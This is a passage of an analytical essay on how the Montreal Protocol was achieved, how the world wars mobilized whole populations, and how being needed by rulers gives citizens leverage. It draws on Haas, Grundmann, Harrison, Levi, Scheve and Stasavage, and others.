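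Governments have since extended the treaty to many of the substitutes. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first generation, still do some damage to ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which followed, don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 phases down HFCs, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects this to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. So far 164 parties have ratified the amendment.

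### Haas's network of experts

The political scientist Peter Haas gives much of the credit for the treaty to an epistemic community, which he defines in *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) as a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to advance. In the ozone case, its members would be people who wanted to protect health and the environment, believed that chlorine from CFCs destroyed ozone, tested claims against atmospheric measurements and computer models, and wanted governments to restrict CFCs. A chemist who studied how chlorine reacts with ozone but took no view on regulation would not belong.

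Haas thinks such networks gain influence when officials are unsure where their country's interest lies. A minister cannot easily work out whether ozone loss decades from now justifies closing a factory today, so he asks the specialists, and their answer shapes his view of the national interest. If some of these specialists take posts in ministries and international organizations, their influence can last long after he leaves office.

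Haas (1992), in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, applies the idea to ozone, describing a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers in several countries. They gathered the evidence, took it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both form their policies. They sometimes persuaded individuals and sometimes took control of the channels through which decisions were made. Haas considers their influence on the United States and DuPont the most important, because once those two changed position, other governments and firms faced a different situation.

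Haas's evidence comes from more than thirty-five interviews and from the files of the US State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Some of it shows how far apart the two sides were. One scientist who worked with an environmental organization called the opponents of regulation "Martians". These sources are good evidence of who advised whom, but weaker evidence that governments would have acted differently without the advice. Haas conducted the interviews between 1988 and 1990, when the treaty was already celebrated as a success and the people who had worked on it had reason to think their work had mattered. He conducted them only in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, which leaves out West Germany and Japan.

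### Did public alarm matter more?

In *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2002) doubts that expert consensus drove the treaty. He points out that in the early 1980s there were six assessments of the ozone problem, which gave opponents of regulation disagreements to exploit. Robert Watson, a leading atmospheric scientist, brought his colleagues together behind a single report, but it did not appear until 1986. The United States had restricted aerosols years earlier based on disputed models, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had agreed on what caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

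Grundmann credits scientists who acted as advocates. Rowland demanded a ban on CFC sprays and later on all CFCs, and he coined the phrase "ozone hole". Many of his colleagues considered him an extremist in the 1970s and early 1980s. Grundmann thinks the public concern these advocates raised was "much more important" than the consensus reports. His main source for this is a book he published in 2001.

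Haas could accept much of this, because an epistemic community does not require every scientist in a field to agree, and Rowland looks like a natural member of one. Haas and Grundmann disagree mainly about whether the scientists got their way by advising officials or by alarming the public.

Grundmann cites newspaper coverage as evidence for public alarm. In the weeks before Montreal, the German press carried two reports on ozone, while the *New York Times* alone carried eight. The United States was pressing for strong controls and the European Community was resisting them, so coverage was heavier where the government wanted stronger controls. But the comparison covers only ten articles in two countries, and the policies could also have shaped the coverage, because a government that campaigns for a treaty makes news. Lang, the chairman of the talks, recalled that the American delegation cultivated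 the media to press reluctant Europeans. He left open whether this had worked or whether the Europeans had reconsidered for their own reasons.

West Germany is also an odd example of a country with a quiet press and a timid policy. Haas cites a *Nature* article from May 1987, four months before the Montreal Protocol, with a headline about West Germany striving to eliminate CFCs by 2000. That goal was more ambitious than anything in the treaty.

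Grundmann's evidence from the lobbying is stronger. Early in 1987 American environmentalists went to Britain, whose government opposed strong controls, and their visit led to television interviews, press articles and questions in Parliament. That April the British government asked the State Department to restrain them, so it probably thought public attention made a difference.

Grundmann also compares ozone with climate change. In 1988 UNEP and the WMO set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on the model of the ozone assessments. It produced a broad scientific consensus, yet the United States still refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The comparison is a fair argument that consensus is not enough, but it does not show that public concern made the difference for ozone, because fossil fuels matter far more to the economy than CFCs ever did. Grundmann replies that Europe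 was making progress on replacing fossil fuels anyway. But he concedes that the oil industry had no equivalent of DuPont, the dominant CFC producer that the others would follow.

### Why DuPont changed sides

By the mid-1980s CFCs were a disappointing business. The collapse of the American aerosol market had left DuPont and its domestic competitors with too much capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. European producers had kept selling CFCs for sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that US manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American aerosol ban.

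The substitutes looked more attractive. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large companies had the money and expertise to make them. Most buyers could afford the increase, because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's price. But nobody would pay five times as much for a substitute while CFCs remained freely available, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market.

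In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran models like those the WMO had used and found that growing CFC production would destroy a significant amount of ozone in almost every scenario. They recommended a limit on production. Steed also believed that strict regulation in the United States was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September, after the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy had announced its own change of position, DuPont endorsed international limits. A treaty would also benefit DuPont by binding its European competitors.

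In March 1988, days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, DuPont went further and announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are less impressed by this, because the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that DuPont could have responded to the report by insisting that the Montreal limits were a reasonable precaution, as most companies that used CFCs continued to do. DuPont may have acted that month because of the report, but its commercial position helps explain why it welcomed a total ban.

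The business explanation is still incomplete. By the late 1970s, CFCs were unprofitable enough to make substitutes interesting to DuPont, and it had identified some possible ones. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because it saw no market for them. By 1986 the situation had changed because the EPA, environmental groups and alarm over Antarctica had made regulation more likely. The scientific case for regulation reached DuPont's management through people such as McFarland, an atmospheric scientist who became the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel. Haas's account describes well how the evidence got inside the company, but it does not explain why DuPont was readier than its competitors to act on it.

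Other firms then determined how fast CFCs could be phased out. Falkner points out that governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on companies to tell them what was possible. Thirteen producers pooled their safety testing of substitutes while competing to bring them to market. Hoechst, the largest German producer, got only 0.5 percent of its turnover from CFCs, so it had little to lose by leaving the business. Electronics manufacturers had long insisted that one solvent, CFC-113, was essential, but companies such as AT&T found ways to clean circuit boards without it or to avoid cleaning them at all. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

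### Where the treaty needed the public

Most people took no part in this. The treaty did not require them to give up refrigeration or serve in the military, and someone whose old refrigerator broke down bought a new one that used a different refrigerant. Specialists assessed the science, diplomats wrote the rules, and engineers changed the products. By the definitions used here, carrying out the treaty was elite coordination. Its indispensable contributors were a handful of chemical companies and the governments of the main producing and consuming countries.

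The public had more influence on whether there would be a treaty than on how it was carried out. American shoppers helped to end CFC sprays in the 1970s, and the frightening image of a hole in the sky made stricter regulation look likely in 1986, before scientists could explain the hole. Without that pressure, DuPont would have had less reason to change sides, and governments would probably have agreed on a weaker treaty or taken longer to agree. Governments might still have acted after the aircraft measurements of 1987 and the Trends Panel report of 1988, so the public may have sped up action by only a few years, but those years matter because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

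Consumers could also influence which substitutes firms adopted. After the Montreal Protocol, firms including Johnson Wax began to advertise "ozone friendly" sprays in Europe. Their competitors adopted hydrocarbons instead of the HCFCs that the chemical industry had hoped to sell them. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten hydrocarbon refrigerators. By 1996 the technology had 90 percent of the German household refrigerator market. The same campaign failed in North America, where safety rules kept the refrigerators out and manufacturers had already chosen HFCs.

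Public pressure gets too much credit for at least one company's decision to stop making CFCs. Hoechst announced in April 1989 that it would end production by 1995, before Greenpeace activists climbed cranes at its Frankfurt plant that summer. Earlier campaigning may have influenced the decision, but Falkner thinks campaigning alone cannot explain it, since Hoechst was already moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable ones.

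### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Countries have phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to WMO figures in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). Because the old chemicals take decades to leave the atmosphere, the ozone layer recovers much more slowly than production falls. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the official 2022 assessment, which projects that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

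The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Recent press accounts put full recovery somewhat later than the 2022 assessment did. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that industrial emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade.

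The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because the negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this use are now slowing the recovery.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend, because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and The Pulse of NH reports that an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, helped it to grow. At its peak on 18 September it covered 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research, estimates that it could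 have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere were still at their 2000 level.

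## What total war required of whole populations

The two world wars took years of people's labour, much of their income and often their lives, whereas the ozone treaty hardly changed most people's daily routines. The economic historian Mark Harrison reports in *The economics of World War II* (1998) that by 1944 the five great powers still fighting had more than 43 million soldiers, probably over a third of the men who had been of working age before the war.

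In an earlier article, *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988), he compared how much four countries committed:

| Country | Workforce in the armed forces, 1943 | Workforce in war industry, 1943 | Peak share of national income spent on the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16% | 19% | 54% (1944) |
| Britain | 22% | 23% | 47% (1943–44) |
| Soviet Union | 23% | 31% | 66% (1942) |
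| Germany | 23% | 14% | 60% (1943) |

War industry here means mainly arms, shipbuilding, engineering, metalworking and chemicals. The income figures leave out supplies a country received from allies or took from conquered territory, but include what the United States gave away. The Soviet figures are the roughest. Harrison had to make assumptions about productivity to estimate the number of war workers. In his 1998 survey, he put the Soviet peak at about three-fifths of national income.

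### Conscription

The Victorian philosopher and economist Henry Sidgwick explained why a very large army has to rely on conscription. A government that hired millions of volunteers at the wages they could earn elsewhere would need taxes high enough to damage the economy. Conscription is a tax in kind, because the state takes a man's labour for less than it would have to pay him to volunteer.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, traced how thirteen great powers recruited their soldiers. Several had conscription long before the French Revolution. The central government decided how many men each region owed and set a rule for choosing them, usually a lottery, but the better-off could often claim an exemption or pay someone to go instead. Most countries ended these privileges only in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century. Russia adopted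 universal conscription in 1874, Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917. Universal conscription enlarged the pool of recruits and may also have encouraged contingent consent, in which people comply more readily when they see that others must too.

Some earlier states had avoided depending on their own people for soldiers by hiring foreigners. Sweden's army in 1632 equalled 19 percent of its population, the highest proportion in the study, but many of its soldiers came from abroad. Governments that did this needed their subjects' taxes more than their service. France could not have hired its 1918 army of more than five million men, over 15 percent of its population.

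### Why armies grew into the millions

Before railways, armies took most of their food from the land they marched through, so a large army had to keep moving or starve. This was one reason Napoleon's armies moved so fast. Trains could bring food, shells and reinforcements from far behind the front, and the telegraph let generals command forces spread over a wide area.

Military historians had long said that railways mattered, and Onorato and colleagues set out to measure how much. They collected figures on army size between 1600 and 2000, counting each country only while it was a great power and at war, which gave them 443 yearly observations. They then compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences such as geography would not distort the results. Their simplest test asks whether armies changed after three dates:

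| Date | What it stands for | Change in army size | Change in share of population serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | French Revolution | 24,000 fewer (could easily be chance) | 0.3 points higher (could easily be chance) |
| 1859 | First major use of railways in a war | 2.03 million more | 2.1 points higher |
| 1970 | Effective cruise missiles | 1.17 million fewer | 2.0 points lower |

Much else changed after 1859, so the date alone is weak evidence for railways. A second test uses the length of each country's track. Every additional 1,000 kilometres was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after allowing for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. Once the calculation includes track and missiles, the 1859 jump in army size shrinks to 219,000 soldiers, which could easily be chance. The jump in the share of the population serving shrinks only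 to 1.2 percentage points, which is still too large to attribute to chance, although the paper's introduction treats both jumps as explained. Railways therefore explain the size of armies better than the share of the population that served.

Onorato and colleagues doubt that governments built railways because they already planned to raise large armies. They cite the economist Dan Bogart, who found that governments under military threat tended to take over their railways, but that state-owned networks then grew more slowly than private ones. More track also went with larger armies in a wider sample of sixty countries since 1816, though there an extra 1,000 kilometres of track went with only 7,000 to 11,000 more soldiers.

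Population growth is a rival explanation. HistoryNet gives it a large role, along with farming improvements that freed young men from the land. It fits the earlier centuries well, because the average wartime army grew from 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 482,000 in the nineteenth while the share of the population serving stayed below 2 percent. But population growth cannot explain why that share doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth century, when the average army reached 2.8 million.

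The finding about 1789 is more surprising, because many scholars date the mass army to the French Revolution. In 1793 the revolutionary government declared the *levée en masse*, which made anyone liable to serve in defence of the nation. France had 732,000 soldiers the next year, twice its previous peak, in 1747. But that was only 2.7 percent of the population, and the share fell to 1.7 percent in 1795. Napoleon let the wealthy buy replacements again, and his army reached 800,000 men in 1812, still 2.7 percent of the population. The French army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large.

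Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, nevertheless write that the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars changed the nature of warfare. They could be right even if Onorato and colleagues are right about the size of armies, since patriotic soldiers may fight differently without being much more numerous. Onorato and colleagues also find some sign that nationalism mattered later. Literacy, which they use as a stand-in for national feeling, went with larger armies only where the railway network was already extensive. Literacy is a crude measure of patriotism, but the result makes sense, because an army of a million men needs supplies however enthusiastic its soldiers are.

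The evidence that precision weapons ended the mass army is much weaker. Few great-power wars took place after 1970, and nuclear weapons spread during the same decades and give similar statistical results. The estimated effect of acquiring cruise missiles is also unstable: a reduction of 427,000 soldiers in the simplest model and 3.7 million in a fuller one, which is more than the size of the average twentieth-century army. When Onorato and colleagues leave out both world wars, the effect disappears, while the one for railways mostly survives. These data are little help in predicting what military automation would do, though it is plausible that a general who can hit a target from hundreds of miles away wants fewer infantrymen. Onorato and colleagues also had to interpolate some population figures, and they warn that the numbers for China may be inflated.

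### Labour for factories and farms

Every man in uniform was one fewer in a factory or on a farm, so governments could easily recruit too many. Harrison estimates that Britain could sustain its effort only if each soldier had about one worker in the defence industries and two more producing food, clothing and other necessities. In March 1941 Churchill limited the ground forces to two million men, a ceiling he later raised slightly. The Soviet Union suffered more from over-recruitment. In the emergencies of 1941 and 1942 it sent even skilled arms workers to the front, and it had no firm limits until November 1942.

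British officials could also decide where people worked, and they rationed workers among industries much as they rationed steel. The United States never had to do this, because it entered the war with many unemployed people and idle factories. Its war workers were also unusually productive, which helps explain how it devoted a larger share of its national income to the war than Britain did, while using a smaller share of its workforce.

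Governments could also bring in people who had not been working. The number of British women in employment rose by 2.2 million between 1939 and 1943. Germany added only about 200,000, but it had less room to expand, because women already made up 36 percent of its workforce before the war, while in Britain their share never exceeded 33 percent. Germany relied instead on foreigners, many of them seized by force, and by 1944 it held 7.5 million prisoners of war and foreign labourers.

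Farmers were also indispensable, and in poor countries they were the hardest group to control. Peasants sold grain to buy goods such as boots and tools. When factories switched to making shells, peasants had less reason to sell, and the cities went hungry. Harrison thinks this helps explain why the economies of the poorer powers gave way first in the First World War, starting with Russia, then Austria-Hungary, then Germany. The Soviet Union was also poor in 1941, but its system of compulsory food procurement prevented farmers from withholding their crops. Britain was rich enough to rely instead on growing more of its own food and rationing what it had.

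### Paying for the war and going without

A government can always print money to pay its soldiers and suppliers. If households then spend that money on a shrinking supply of civilian goods, prices rise and factories have a reason to keep making those goods. Wartime governments therefore needed households to spend less.

Withholding income tax from wages let the treasury collect the money before workers could spend it, instead of waiting until the end of the year. The United States began withholding tax from most wages in 1943 and Britain in 1944. War bonds were gentler because households lent the government money and got it back with interest years later, when factories could make cars and furniture again.

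Under rationing, a shopper had to hand over a coupon from a ration book as well as the price, so a rich family could not simply outbid a poor one for butter. The system depended on people following the rules in millions of small purchases, because a grocer who sold to favoured customers without coupons left less for everyone else.

How much people had to give up depended on whether the economy could grow. American output rose by about half during the war, which covered about two-thirds of the increase in war spending from the country's own resources, and household consumption kept rising. Britain's output rose by more than a quarter, which covered just over half of the increase, and it had to cut other uses of its resources to cover the rest.

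Soviet output fell by more than two-fifths between 1940 and 1942 as the Germans advanced, while the share of it used for the war more than tripled. On Harrison's 1988 figures, the resources left for everything else, including investment, food and clothing, must have fallen by about three-quarters. Germany had occupied land that held more than a third of the prewar population, so these resources had to support fewer people, but each person still had far less.

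### What planners could not do themselves

Planners could order more than their countries could produce. Britain and the United States both built some arms factories that then stood idle because they lacked workers or materials. By mid-1942 American agencies had placed war contracts worth more than everything the country had produced in 1941. There was not enough steel to fill them all, and it took eighteen months to work out a coherent system for deciding whose contracts came first.

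Individual leaders often got credit for what others had done. Churchill's friend Lord Beaverbrook became minister of aircraft production in 1940 and won a reputation for "magical" results during the Battle of Britain. Harrison cites later research that gives more weight to the factories and designs Beaverbrook inherited and to the shock of France's defeat. Beaverbrook's habit of grabbing resources may also have disrupted other industries.

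The Soviet Union in 1941 is a striking case of people acting without a plan. Moscow ordered the evacuation of arms factories from the path of the German army, but Harrison writes that local people carried out much of the move on their own initiative, and that workers began converting civilian plants before anyone told them to, though he does not measure how common this was. By the end of the year arms output had multiplied, but the rest of the economy was in "an utter shambles", short of coal, electricity, transport and food for the workers. People acting on local initiative could produce guns for the next battle, but they could not decide how to divide the country's steel between guns and locomotives. The Soviet leadership restored a rough balance only at the end of 1942.

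Harrison has changed his mind about how much planning mattered. Economists once noticed that the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States ranked in the same order, from highest to lowest, on both centralization and mobilization. By 1998 he considered this pattern misleading. The Soviet economy mobilized fastest while its administration was in chaos, and Japan centralized heavily but did not reach a high level of mobilization until shortly before its economy collapsed. He now thinks a country's ability to keep food, fuel and materials moving under attack mattered more.

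### Force and willingness

All the major powers used both force and persuasion. Britain could imprison a man who ignored his call-up, and many Soviet citizens fought willingly for their country. The balance between the two is hard to measure because the same person can feel both pressures, and army payrolls don't record whether a soldier served willingly or out of fear.

Before 1914 military planners feared that civilians would not endure a long modern war. In *On the Road to Modern War*, Showalter (2014) writes that by 1915 leaders found they could count on a commitment nobody had expected. He attributes it to patriotism, conformity and passivity, though historians still debate how much each contributed. Passivity may have mattered more than one would think from patriotic memoirs, since armies can use conscripts who only follow orders. Showalter describes a culture of "minimal compliance"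 among the peasants whom the Soviet Union drafted between the wars, yet the Red Army went on to defeat Germany.

Dictatorships mobilized on a scale comparable to that of democracies. In Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union committed a larger share of both its workforce and its income to the war than Britain did, while Nazi Germany committed a larger share of its income but a smaller share of its workforce. These figures fit poorly with Mann's suggestion that Britain mobilized more fully than either country. The Soviet Union also mobilized fastest, shifting 44 percent of its national product to the war in two years, compared with at most 38 percent in Britain. But dictatorship did not guarantee success, since Fascist Italy never shifted more than 15 percent in two years. Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov conclude in *That is why Mark Harrison is "right and wrong"* that economic circumstances affected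 the scale of mobilization more than the political system did.

Onorato and colleagues find that, other things being equal, democratic great powers had a modestly larger share of their population under arms, by about 1.3 percentage points, though their armies were not clearly larger. Voting rights may have made people more willing to serve, or governments may have extended the vote because they needed soldiers. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

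Germany's occupation of Europe shows how much a state could get without consent. Harrison reports that Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. It got far less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe, even though it had gone to war to obtain their food and materials. Force worked best where factories, railways and records already existed and people kept going to work.

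The Nazi leadership was more hesitant to compel labour at home. According to Harrison, the Reich Labour Office resisted compulsory service for German workers until the Allies landed in Normandy in 1944, preferring to bring in foreign slaves.

Neither force nor enthusiasm could sustain a war effort indefinitely. In the First World War, Russia, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire strained their people and railways past breaking point. Showalter dates each state's turning point to when its people could no longer support what their government was doing.

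## How being needed gives a population influence

A ruler who needs soldiers, workers or taxpayers has to worry that they will refuse. He can threaten them, but offering them something in return may be safer or easier. People who can withhold something he needs therefore have leverage over him. Governments needed so many people to fight the world wars that the population's leverage should have been unusually strong, which makes the wars a good test of the argument.

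### How much a ruler would concede

A simple formula illustrates the mechanism:

Most the ruler will concede = *p* × min(*V*, *s*)

Suppose people's cooperation is worth *V* to a ruler, the best substitute costs *s*, and the chance that people refuse together if he offers nothing is *p*. If they refuse, he can go without and lose *V*, or pay *s* for the substitute. He will choose the smaller loss, so his expected loss is that amount multiplied by *p*. He has no reason to concede more than this to prevent a refusal.

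Suppose that the conscripts' service is worth 100 to the ruler (*V*), the probability that they refuse together is 0.5 (*p*), and foreign mercenaries could replace them for 80. The ruler will concede at most 0.5 × 80 = 40. If the price of mercenaries falls to 10, he will concede at most 5. The conscripts' service is worth as much as before, and they are as likely to refuse, but they have lost seven-eighths of their leverage. Better organization can't restore it, because the ruler would concede at most 10 even if they were certain to refuse together.

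The formula gives an upper limit, and actual concessions may be much smaller. A ruler will concede less if concessions only reduce the chance of refusal without eliminating it, and he may prefer to spend the money on police. The formula also leaves out revolution. Soldiers who refuse to fight the enemy may turn on the ruler, and he might concede far more to stay in power than their service is worth to him.

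The chance that people will refuse together is the hardest of the three quantities to judge. Soldiers face the same free-rider problem as in Olson's flood wall example, because each would prefer that the others risk being shot for mutiny.

### Levi's contingent consent

The political scientist Margaret Levi asked why people comply with conscription when serving may get them killed and one man's absence hardly affects a war. Her answer is contingent consent. In *The Contingencies of Consent*, Levi (1997) argues that citizens are unlikely to feel obliged to obey officials who they think have ignored their interests or betrayed them. Willing citizens also become less willing when they discover that others are not contributing, so refusal could spread quickly once it is visible.

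Fairness between citizens may explain why governments stopped letting rich men buy their way out of the army. *The Price of Citizenship* (Levi 1997) describes nineteenth-century rulers who had become better at conscripting men from the countryside but still had to appease voters and secure the conscripts' cooperation. Both autocratic and democratic states struck new bargains of this kind.

One way to test the theory is to look at who refuses military service. In *A Weapon Against War*, Levi and DeTray (1992) studied conscientious objectors, who refuse on grounds of conscience. Some are pacifists who would reject any war, and others are opportunists who want to stay out of danger. Levi and DeTray were interested in a third group, who object because they think a particular war is wrong or the government is acting unfairly, and who will accept some hardship, within limits, to say so.

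In the United States, there were about 4 recognized objectors for every 1,000 men inducted in the Second World War, 16 in 1952, during the Korean War, and 142 in 1970, during the Vietnam War. Objecting had also become easier. In the First World War, the army court-martialled 450 men who refused every kind of service and sentenced 17 of them to death, though it commuted those sentences. By the Second World War, objectors went before civilian courts, which could imprison them for at most five years, and in 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that they no longer had to believe in a supreme being. Levi and DeTray say they cannot tell how much of the increase came from easier rules and how much from opposition to the war. Korea is the most useful comparison, because objecting was about as hard as in the Second World War but the rate was roughly four times as high.

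They also argue that harsh treatment kept the number of objectors low in the First World War, even though that war was less popular than the Second. Their figures support this only in part. About 0.27 percent of registered men applied for objector status in the First and 0.21 percent in the Second, so harsh treatment did not clearly discourage applications. It may have led men to give up their objection later, since about 80 percent of the objectors the army took in soon did so.

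For *Reluctant Citizens?* (2026), Fresco collected records of draft evasion in 206 Italian districts between 1862 and 1912, when few Italians could vote. An average of 16.2 percent of men evaded the draft in the province of Naples, compared with 0.4 percent in Siena. Evasion was lower where towns spent more on charity, which Fresco uses to measure what the state did for citizens. It also tended to be lower where more people belonged to mutual aid societies, his measure of trust between citizens, but that result is clear only for 1904. Both results fit Levi's theory, though towns that spent more on charity may also have been better run in other ways, which could explain their lower evasion.

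Unfair treatment is a poor guide to who will refuse to serve, particularly when the army offers poor men a wage. Many French Canadians opposed conscription in 1917, and some evaded it or deserted. But Levi (1997) points out in *Giving and Refusing Consent* that Irishmen volunteered for the nineteenth-century British army, and Black Americans for Vietnam, in disproportionate numbers, although both groups suffered discrimination.

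### Soldiers who refused in 1917 and 1918

In April 1917 the French general Robert Nivelle promised a breakthrough on the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris. The attack failed with very heavy casualties, and over the next two months soldiers in about half of France's divisions took part in mutinies. Most of them were willing to defend their trenches but would not make another hopeless attack. Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle, gave them more regular leave and better food, and launched only small, well-prepared offensives. The army also executed around fifty men. The soldiers gained better conditions and a change of strategy, but not new political rights, which most had not asked for.

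The Russian government lost control altogether. In March 1917 protests over bread spread through Petrograd, the capital. The tsar ordered the garrison to suppress them, and after some units had fired on the crowds, regiment after regiment changed sides. He abdicated within days. The Provisional Government that followed promised elections and civil liberties but stayed in the war. When it launched an offensive that summer, many soldiers refused to fight or went home. The Bolsheviks took power in November, promising peace and land. In January 1918 they shut down the elected Constituent Assembly after one session. The soldiers' refusal to obey had brought down two governments, but it did not give the population lasting control over the Bolshevik government.

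During the First World War, the Kaiser promised to reform Prussia's electoral system, which gave the rich more weight, but conservatives in the Prussian parliament blocked the change. Even after years of war, the need for soldiers was not enough to make them accept it. In late October 1918, German admirals planned a final battle against the British fleet while their own government was seeking an armistice. Sailors refused to put to sea, and within days their revolt had spread from Kiel to cities across the country. The Kaiser fell on 9 November, and three days later the new government announced equal voting rights for men and women. The revolt probably did little to cause Germany's defeat, because the German army had been retreating since the summer.

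All three armies endured terrible losses for years before soldiers refused orders in large numbers. In the Johan Skytte Prize's *Why die for the state?*, an essay on Levi's work, Li Bennich-Björkman suggests that people revolt when the reasons for their consent crumble and they can also see an alternative. The first mutineers in Petrograd and Kiel may have provided that alternative by showing others that they could refuse.

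### Did conscription raise taxes on the rich?

Governments can also make concessions before anyone mutinies, and the best evidence for this concerns taxes. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage recorded the top rate of income tax in 20 countries between 1800 and 2013. In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), they estimate that mobilization for a mass war (by their definition, one in which at least 2 percent of the population serves in the military) raised the top rate by 15 or 17 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. They find no evidence that giving all men the vote raised it.

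The biggest change in top tax rates came with the First World War. The law professor Daniel Hemel reports in his book review *Taxation as Compensation* that the top rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920 in the countries that mobilized, and from 10 to 17 percent in those that did not. Poorer people's taxes increased much less. In Britain, total taxes on an income of £100 a year rose from 5.4 to 9.9 percent between 1913 and 1918, while taxes on an income of £10,000 rose from 8 to 42.5 percent.

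Scheve and Stasavage explain this by ideas of fairness. Voters think a state that sends poor men to die should at least take money from the rich. In April 1917 Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth", and by July the government had introduced an income tax bill. In the British Parliament, arguments that the rich should pay to compensate for other sacrifices or privileges rose from under 6 percent of claims about tax fairness before the war to 62 percent during it.

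Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more than persuasion. The army needed young men, and most of them came from poor and middle-class families, so those families could ask for more in return. Talk of fairness may only have made the bargain sound respectable. He concedes he cannot tell which explanation is right, and neither easily explains what happened later. The top American income tax rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent just as the government was sending more troops to Vietnam.

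Governments may instead have taxed the rich simply because they needed money to pay their war debts. Scheve and Stasavage reply that the most financially desperate countries were not the ones that taxed the rich most. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) compares places within England and Wales, which all shared the same national debt. He uses the home addresses of nearly 840,000 British war dead to estimate the death rate among conscripts in each constituency. For each additional percentage point in that rate, left-wing parties won about 0.47 points more of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from constituencies with more deaths were also more likely to support progressive taxes, especially if they were Conservatives. Tchaouchev does not rule out that debt also mattered.

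His results are stronger evidence for fairness than for leverage. By the time of these elections the war was over and most of the soldiers had gone home, so their families had little military service left to withhold and influenced taxes by voting instead. War deaths did not always push voters to the left. Tchaouchev cites research on Germany which found that places with more war dead gave more support to the extreme right.

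Elections may also help explain why some wartime governments taxed the rich more than others. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's models, mobilization raised the top tax rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point elsewhere. In their other model, the figures are 16 and 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Dorr and Shin (2020) argue in *War, inequality, and taxation*, a study of up to 18 countries, that mass war raised the tax burden on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

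### Public services and propaganda

A government can also motivate soldiers with public services. *Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain why this makes more sense for a large army. If a ruler promises his soldiers 1 million gold coins, each gets a thousand coins in an army of a thousand mercenaries, but only one in an army of a million conscripts. But many people can benefit from the same railway or health service at once. Soldiers have a reason to fight hard if they believe that a foreign conqueror would take these services away or run them badly.

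A ruler can also make people value their nation more. Alesina and colleagues distinguish positive nation-building, such as teaching a common language and culture, from negative nation-building, which is propaganda against the enemy. In their model, positive nation-building and public services reinforce each other, because people who want the same things benefit more from the same services. Hatred of the enemy is a substitute for services. A government that can't raise enough taxes to provide them will choose propaganda, which lets the elite keep more of the tax revenue.

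The historical evidence for the model is suggestive. Defence, courts and police took almost 60 percent of European government spending in 1850–70 but only about 30 percent in 1920–38, as spending on other public services grew. In wartime Britain, Lloyd George promised public housing and health reforms in 1917, and the Beveridge Report proposed a social security system in 1942. Alesina and colleagues also cite a study finding that American areas that received more welfare spending in the 1930s supported the war effort more in the 1940s. But European governments had other reasons to spend more on services, including richer taxpayers and a wider electorate, and the model's predictions do not distinguish these from military need.

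### Did military service win people the vote?

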